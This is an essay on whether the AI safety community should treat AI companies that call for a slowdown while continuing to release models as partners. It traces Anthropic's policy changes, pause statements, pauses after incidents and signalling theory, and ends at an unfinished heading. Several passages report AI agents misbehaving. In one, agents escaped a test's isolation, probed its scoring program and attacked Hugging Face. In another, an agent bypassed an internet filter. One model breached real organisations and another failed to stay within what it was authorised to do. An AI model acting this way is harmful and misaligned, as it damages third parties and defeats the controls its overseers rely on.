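# Should the AI safety community accept as partners companies that call for a slowdown but keep racing?

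## The question, the parties and the kinds of partnership

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work has time to keep up. Earlier that month Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and its rival OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed Amodei's idea. But according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, nobody named a forthcoming model that would arrive later because of it. The sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay.

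Amodei warns of loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, as the columnist Parmy Olson recounts in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* Anthropic's leaders agree about the risk, and at least in words about part of the remedy, with people who work on reducing these dangers, but its engineers keep building the technology they all fear. Whether the safety community treats such a company as a partner affects where researchers take jobs, which bills campaigners support and who inspects unreleased models.

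A half-loaf company is one that sincerely supports a slowdown in public but slows only slightly or not at all while its rivals continue. The name comes from the proverb that half a loaf is better than none, meaning that someone who cannot get everything should take the part on offer. That is good advice only if taking the part does not spoil the chance of getting the rest, and much of the dispute is about whether it does.

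One forecasting group's modelled estimates suggest that Anthropic has slowed, but only slightly. At the end of November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model somewhat underestimates the effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using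 each new frontier model (a model at or near the highest capability reached so far) in research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects this rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the coming acceleration.

### Sincerity, words, incentives and conduct

People who argue about these companies often mix up four things: whether the leaders are sincere, what they say, what they have an incentive to do, and what the company does.

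The executives' fear of AI may well be real. David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the idea that it is a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", since worries about extinction go back decades, to before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In his account, the chief executives are a few years from building something that scares them, and they want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe it will happen. Someone who thinks this way can be sincere and still race, so proof of sincerity would settle less than both admirers and critics tend to assume.

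Calls for a slowdown need to be checked for what they commit anyone to. In June 2026, headlines reported that Anthropic had called for a pause on AI development. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, replied in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* that the company wanted people to discuss an "option" it did not plan to take, which he called "cost-free" rhetoric. His reading of the text is a separate claim from his guess at the motive, because a company can honestly make a statement that doesn't bind it to anything.

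AI companies have commercial reasons both to keep racing and to call for a slowdown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the largest offering in history, and shareholders who invest that much expect products. But the investor Michael Burry, whom Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes, argued that a slowdown benefits incumbents at a moment when competition "is coming up fast". The companies could gain from calling for a slowdown and still believe what they say about it.

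Conduct is the easiest of the four to observe, but it is mixed. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed examples of Anthropic's racing behaviour, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety framework (the company's policy on which dangers trigger which safeguards) that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei responded with examples of restraint, including the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that these were substantial sacrifices, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice.

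Most of the public argument concerns Anthropic, but the same four tests apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, whose leaders all backed slower development that autumn. A company whose leaders see no need to slow down does not count as a half-loaf company, even if it tests its products carefully.

### The AI safety community

The AI safety community, the other party to the proposed partnership, consists of researchers, non-profits, funders, campaigners and forum writers who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces the field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Universities long regarded the subject as fringe, so the people working on it built their own institutions.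 Redwood Research and Apollo Research do technical safety work as non-profits, METR evaluates frontier models, the MATS programme trains newcomers, and much of the discussion takes place on a web forum, LessWrong. The money comes largely from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar. The best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had by Transformer's count given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

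Some members of this community work at the AI companies, and many others used to. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center first housed METR, worked at OpenAI and later led safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. A reporter for Transformer thought it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers at a frontier company or in the same office. This is an impression rather than a survey finding, but it probably wouldn't surprise anyone familiar with the field.

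The AI safety community's ties to the companies go back to the companies' founding. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Safety researchers from OpenAI founded Anthropic, and most of its early money came from people persuaded by its safety pitch. In a GPT-3-era essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the situation to a world in which Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties.

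Many of the people in the AI safety community who must judge a company work there or have friends or former colleagues who do. These ties give them knowledge that outsiders lack and let them exchange information quickly, as the work requires. They also give them reasons to think well of the company. Transformer's sources mostly believed that people handle this tension in good faith, though it creates at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

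### Five separable kinds of partnership

"Partnership" covers at least five activities, and a person can take up any of them without the rest.

- Working for the company. Hubinger does this while saying in public that AI could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over much the same fear.
- Funding it, as the early investors in Anthropic did.
- Endorsing it, which means telling others that the company, or something it has done, deserves support. Lifland's response to Amodei opens with a very small endorsement: he commends him for setting out his thoughts in public.
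- Campaigning with it for laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei set out Anthropic's support for bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A non-profit that lobbies for the same bill is, for that purpose, the company's ally.
- Testing its models. METR examined Anthropic's risk report and, as Mowshowitz relates, questioned its methods while agreeing that the risk was low.

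The company gains something different from each kind of partnership. An employee supplies labour, and an investor supplies capital. An endorsement improves the company's reputation with recruits, customers and legislators. A joint campaign helps it win votes for a bill, which may be a good one. Outside testing is harder to classify because it informs the public but also makes the company look responsible. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Amodei proposes giving embedded evaluators (outside testers with access similar to an employee's) an office, a badge and a company laptop. They would work inside the company, but their job would be to report when it breaks its word.

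In practice, a person can accept one kind of partnership with a company and reject another. Mowshowitz, for example, would campaign with Anthropic on some laws but would not vouch for its strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he supports three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. He also agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further and should not weaken the companies' liability for harm. But in the same article he calls the safety standard Anthropic hopes to bring its rivals up to "woefully inadequate".

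### Pause, pacing, and who goes first

A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable models. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, without halting development. Amodei and Altman have both said they want pacing. Altman wrote that AI progress will continue to be rapid, but "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

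Either measure can be unilateral or conditional. In a unilateral slowdown, a company slows down regardless of what its rivals do. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, asked for roughly this when he said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow their own development if their unreleased models are really dangerous. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example. In a conditional slowdown, a company slows down only if named rivals do too, under verifiable rules. Anthropic argued for the condition in a June 2026 post, quoted by Olson, saying that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. Tech Trenches dismisses such a pledge as one that "never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse.

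That objection is strong against a vague condition, but weaker against one that names the rivals and includes a way to verify what they do. Embedded evaluators matter to the plan mainly because of this need for verification, and Amodei calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes Hassabis's proposal for an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

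### The positions

Those who favour engagement, meaning partnership for the sake of influence, assume that someone will build this technology anyway. If so, it matters a great deal who leads and how carefully they work, and people inside or close to a company can change that. In Amodei's "race to the top", the companies' own version of the argument, a careful firm that succeeds commercially shows that good practices are affordable, and competition pushes the others to copy them. Alexander added that a shaming campaign most hurts the companies that respond to shaming, and if those slow down, the lead passes to firms that care less. The community would also lose the companies' safety teams and its access to their latest models. Even a severe critic, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23, concedes part of this case. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 thinks that Anthropic's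 commercial success gives it valuable influence over policy and that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The opposing view is that engagement lends credibility to racing. In what Transformer describes as safety-washing, executives warn that their product could be catastrophic, then reassure the public that they are the responsible people who must build it before irresponsible people do. The reassurance works better when respected safety researchers staff the company, praise it and test its models. On this view, the partner's reputation helps the company compete, and the whole field moves faster as a result. Amodei concedes that his race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic induces its rivals to race toward safer practice and superintelligence at the same time.

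Alexander calls the most demanding form of this view SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". His definition, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is that companies that take the danger seriously must stop whatever their rivals do, their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and countries should restrict AI without waiting for other countries. Alexander coined the term to argue against the view. He supports a global pause, but he expects the attempt to get one will probably fail, and he does not want to have driven the most safety-minded people out of the companies by then. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Two people can thus want the same pause and disagree entirely about whether a safety researcher should work at Anthropic, largely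 because they differ on how likely they think the pause is and what they think would be left to work with if it failed.

Some sceptics are outside this debate. US Vice President JD Vance said that the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and others regard the threat of extinction as fiction. The choice of partners in reducing catastrophic risk hardly matters to someone who thinks there is no such risk.

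Much of the detailed writing on the subject takes a middle position, cooperating with a company on some things and criticising it on others. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and he likes the idea of a legally required waiting period before a new model can help to build its successor. He also wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an international deal is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail, and then slowly. He and Amodei differ because they disagree about how hard the problem is. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and writes as though a domestic slowdown might be enough. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, to learn how to build superintelligent AI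 safely. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic as a whole. He argues that the company looks like a good partner with some faults to correct if safety mostly requires careful operation by people who care, but that being better than its rivals is little comfort if safety requires much more than that.

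## What the companies said about slowing down and what they did

The heads of the big AI companies warned about their technology well before they talked of slowing it down. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but committed them to nothing. Two months earlier another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none of the three signed that request. Musk signed it, as The Indian Express recalled in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and that July he announced his own AI company.

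Also that July, OpenAI promised to spend 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on working out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new "superalignment" team set up to do this. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote as he left that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had given outsiders no way to check the share, so they can't tell exactly how far it fell short.

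### February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a more elaborate promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. If a model reached a named level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place before going further. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and defined the nearer ones in detail but left the later ones mostly blank. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did.

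*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, traces how an exception in a footnote to Anthropic's safety policy grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle, although Anthropic let people believe otherwise.

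Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and contains no general pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, which are mainly against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It will also publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. The more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, are now industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" by itself.

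Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both set out in an appendix. Both situations involve only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
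- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In a close race between companies with uneven safeguards, which is roughly the race of 2026, neither promise applies.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its danger thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive.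 Government action had been slow, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, judged that the strictest security standard they had defined was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easy definitions for the levels it had left blank and then met them, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

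Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* mostly as a correction of design flaws, writing for himself rather than for the company. He had never wanted such policies to make responsible companies slow down alone. He expects that a lone pause would look like crying wolf as long as the evidence of danger stays ambiguous. He concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also thinks it implausible that the rest of the industry would slow down alongside Anthropic. That is awkward for the company, because a few months later its public position on slowing down depended on that possibility.

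Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy and then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would break. The old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger enormous costs. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and in most cases judges for itself whether it has met them.

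The change also shifts the burden of proof. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to invoke an exception to carry on without the promised safeguards, which would have been embarrassing. Now it carries on by default, and Anthropic itself decides whether the conditions for a delay hold. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic has kept revising the policy since, but Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, still has the appendix on competitors.

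### June 2026: the option to pause

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark about AI that speeds up its own development. It reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the authors admit that counting lines overstates the gain. If the trend went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Favaro and Clark think this could make people more likely to lose control of AI.

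Anthropic's essay says the world would benefit from being able "to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" while institutions and safety research caught up. Anthropic "expect[s]" that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if there were a system for verifying that developers around the world had really slowed or stopped. The essay acknowledges that this is far off. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and somebody would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who judges. One company could pause by itself immediately, but the essay says this would mainly change who is in front.

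Scientific American reported that Anthropic thinks companies should be ready to slow down, which is close to what Favaro and Clark wrote. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", which is not what they wrote. Marcus corrected this, as did ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that when Clark was asked on CNN whether the industry should slow or pause, he began with the technology Anthropic had built and went on: "We're going to keep building it." Days later, OpenAI published a similar essay by Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In it, they said they wanted an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, including a slowdown "when needed", and restated their goal of building an automated AI researcher.

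ControlAI is right about what the companies wrote. It also argues that they are deliberately vague so that each audience, from worried employees to eager investors, hears something it likes, while the company stays free to do as it pleases. Its evidence is mostly OpenAI's record on regulation. Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023. By 2025, OpenAI was warning that rules would reduce America's advantage over China and lobbying to override state laws. In spring 2026, it endorsed state legislation in Illinois, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability. This record looks like opportunism, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which ControlAI accuses of the same tactic partly because Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI.

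David Sacks complained that Anthropic was warning of catastrophe while racing ahead. In a post quoted by Outlook Business, he summed up its position as wanting the government "to save us from... you". Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thought the proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently, because several companies were already moving towards tougher model reviews. Five days after the essay, Anthropic published the safety documentation for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder described Fable 5 as the first public model in Anthropic's most powerful class.

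### July 2026: the employees' letter

Someone who doesn't call for a pause can still do something useful. Mowshowitz made that case in July in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, though he was discussing a letter from AI company employees, not answering ControlAI. He argues that the tools for a slowdown have to exist before anyone needs them. These include ways to check what other developers are doing, capable government agencies, and working relations between companies and between countries, all of which take a long time to build. If an emergency comes first, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much cruder methods. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, doesn't know whether AI development will ever need to slow down, but thinks having no plan for a slowdown would be negligent.

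This is a good answer to anyone who thinks talk of an "option" is worthless, but it doesn't make the June essay a call for a pause. It also leaves open what the companies have done to build the option they praise. In June Anthropic promised research and a series of conversations with policymakers, academics and rival companies, and committed to publishing the results.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in late July with 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies. Their one request was that the US government support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI research might soon run largely by itself and outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, while every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

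The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down then. They did not say what level of danger should trigger a slowdown, ask their own employers for a promise, or mention extinction. Mowshowitz would have gone somewhat further, but he thinks they judged this well because people could sign even if they disagreed about how large the danger is or whether it is time to act. A signature therefore shows little more than support for preparation.

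About half of the letter's signatures came from Anthropic. According to figures Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed by 28 July, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and Google DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, but the gap between the companies is large. Amodei signed, as did Pachocki and several other senior people at OpenAI. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies, though OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

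The letter later gathered more than 1,300 signatures, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that cites it in a set of policy proposals. One proposal is for the US government to use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research. So the letter has at least helped people working on the option it describes.

### July and August 2026: accidents and pauses

That summer the companies stopped some of their work, mostly because something had gone wrong. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined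 the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level of cyber danger at which its safety framework requires the strictest precautions. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced that it had also suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) that prepares its latest models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned such run for a frontier model.

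*Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's own account, says that run restarted on 28 August. The Indian Express was still reporting it as on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI's account is probably more reliable. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted.

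Anthropic had accidents too. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Some of the breaches happened as early as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after this announcement.

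These stops were all reactions to an accident or an alarming assessment, and they covered only some of the companies' work. They were responsible, but they weren't decisions to slow down overall. Still, neither company waited for its rivals to stop first, although both had argued that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. OpenAI lost two weeks of some of its training and still released its flagship model in early September. That is modest evidence that a company can survive a short stop by itself, but it is little evidence about whether one could survive a six-month stop.

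Companies did not choose all the restrictions on their models. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). The press was soon covering a dispute between Anthropic and the government. Such an order can reduce a model's use, but it isn't evidence that the company showed restraint.

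### September 2026: "pacing" and the replies to it

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* says he had become convinced that investing in safety was no longer enough, both because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He doesn't see the attack as OpenAI's problem alone and wants every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them.

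This was a big change in what he was willing to say. Two years earlier, according to ControlAI, he had called a pause the most extreme version of an extreme position. In the essay he says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

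His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company admits a team of these outside testers to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, without waiting for its rivals.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
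3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The part Anthropic took on alone lets outsiders see what it is doing but doesn't by itself slow the company down. Any agreed limit on speed comes in the later steps and depends on other companies and governments, much as in the June essay. The September text is firmer about the goal, since Amodei writes that companies "must" slow down, while Favaro and Clark only wanted slowing down to be an option.

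Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied favourably, but they offered different things. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. The next day he added that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. This went further than Amodei, who had treated the law as an obstacle to some forms of coordination. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished, and he pointed to his earlier proposal for an industry standards body. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and The Indian Express reports no accompanying commitment. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and announced a code of conduct for his company's models, but he also wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster.

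Others in the industry objected to the companies making the proposal. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it "a cartel by any other name" because the market leaders wanted competition rules bent so that they could set terms for everyone else. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei wrote, and argues against letting him set the pace.

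Amodei needed help from the US and Chinese governments, but the responses from both countries were discouraging. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described Amodei's essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, concluded that a slowdown probably wasn't going to happen. As long as this resistance lasts, Tech Trenches' objection to conditional pledges also applies to Amodei's plan.

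### The models that followed

The companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by the end of the month. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. These dates, which critics emphasized, are weaker evidence than they look, because companies usually start work on a model months before releasing it. A sincere change of course in September wouldn't show up in the release calendar until later. The start of the next big training run is better evidence, and Anthropic delayed its run by at least six weeks, as Amodei disclosed at the end of November.

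OpenAI had meanwhile paused work again. On 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got round a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run. By 25 September it had said that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to misbehaving agents. The pause was broader than the one in August and had no end date. OpenAI said only that it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

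A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI withheld a product because it had failed a test. Doing so reduces sales but needn't slow research, since a company can often keep using the model internally. OpenAI's pause on tool use was in force at about the same time and may have prevented much of that internal use.

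### Words, partial action and costly action

The table lists the companies' main statements and what they did afterwards. The later actions did not always result from the statements, and OpenAI's pauses, for example, had other causes.

| Date | Company | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Their leaders rank AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war | All three go on building more capable models |
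| July 2023 | OpenAI | Promises 20% of its secured computing power for alignment research | Dissolves the team in May 2024; Fortune's sources say it never got the share |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Commits not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Drops the general pledge in February 2026 |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic | Wants the world to have the option to slow or pause | Publishes safety documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days later |
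| June 2026 | OpenAI | Wants an international body able to coordinate a slowdown | Suspends some training in August after its agents attack Hugging Face; starts releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Endorse the employees' request for tools to pace AI development | Both promise in September to admit embedded evaluators |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic | "We must slow the pace" | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later; discloses a training delay of at least six weeks in November |
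| 12–13 September 2026 | OpenAI | Agrees on pacing | Pauses much of its work on its top models after new incidents; shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September 2026 | Google DeepMind | Calls Amodei's direction correct | Announces Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| September 2026 | SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Musk attaches no commitment to his reply |

The 2023 extinction statement, the two companies' June essays, and their endorsements of the employees' letter all count as words only. So do Hassabis's and Musk's replies in September, although Hassabis at least had a worked-out proposal. OpenAI's promise of computing power started as more than words. If Kahn's sources are right, the company delivered some of it and then let the rest lapse, which is a reason to give little credit for future spending that outsiders can't check. These statements may all have been sincere, and some helped make a slowdown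 a respectable subject, but none required a company to build anything more slowly.

Partial action includes Anthropic's risk reports, promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit evaluators, and Anthropic's weeks-long pause of its riskier training environments. Each requires the company to do work or give up some control. The new RSP is hard to classify because it added the risk reports but removed the pledge to pause. Removing the pledge was a step backwards on slowing down, at least on paper. How large a step depends on whether Anthropic would have honoured the pledge, which Williams and Freund doubted.

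OpenAI made the biggest sacrifice of the summer and autumn when it suspended training twice, held back its largest planned run and gave up a release that was weeks away. Anthropic's leaders said more about slowing down, but up to the end of September Anthropic had stopped nothing on that scale. This doesn't make OpenAI the more cautious company, because it had the worse accidents and part of its sacrifice resulted from its own failure to contain its agents. Anthropic's later training delay was a different kind of step because it held back the start of a new model, though Lifland expects it to have little effect.

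## How much a call for a slowdown reveals about a company

A company gives up very little by calling for a slowdown, and the call doesn't bind it to anything. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be useful. For example, two friends who want to have dinner together can settle on a restaurant by text, because neither gains by lying. It becomes less reliable when the sender can gain by misleading people, and an AI company may gain if recruits, legislators and safety researchers think it more willing to slow down than it is.

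A costly signal is an act that is informative because a company that did not mean it would lose too much by doing it. A used-car guarantee is an example. A dealer with sound cars can offer one cheaply because few cars come back, but a dealer with bad cars would lose more on repairs than he gained in sales, so he doesn't offer one. Buyers can therefore learn something about a car's condition from whether the dealer guarantees it.

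An act separates a company that would really slow down from one that wouldn't if two conditions hold:

- for the willing company, the cost of the act is below the benefit;
- for the unwilling company, the cost of the act is above the benefit.

Both companies gain a better reputation from the act, but the willing company also gets something it wants for its own sake, such as a safer model or a slower race, so it will give up more to perform it. If the act is worthwhile for both companies, both perform it and observers cannot tell which one is willing. Even an act that requires a large sacrifice is therefore informative only if the unwilling company has a reason to avoid it.

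### An example with invented numbers

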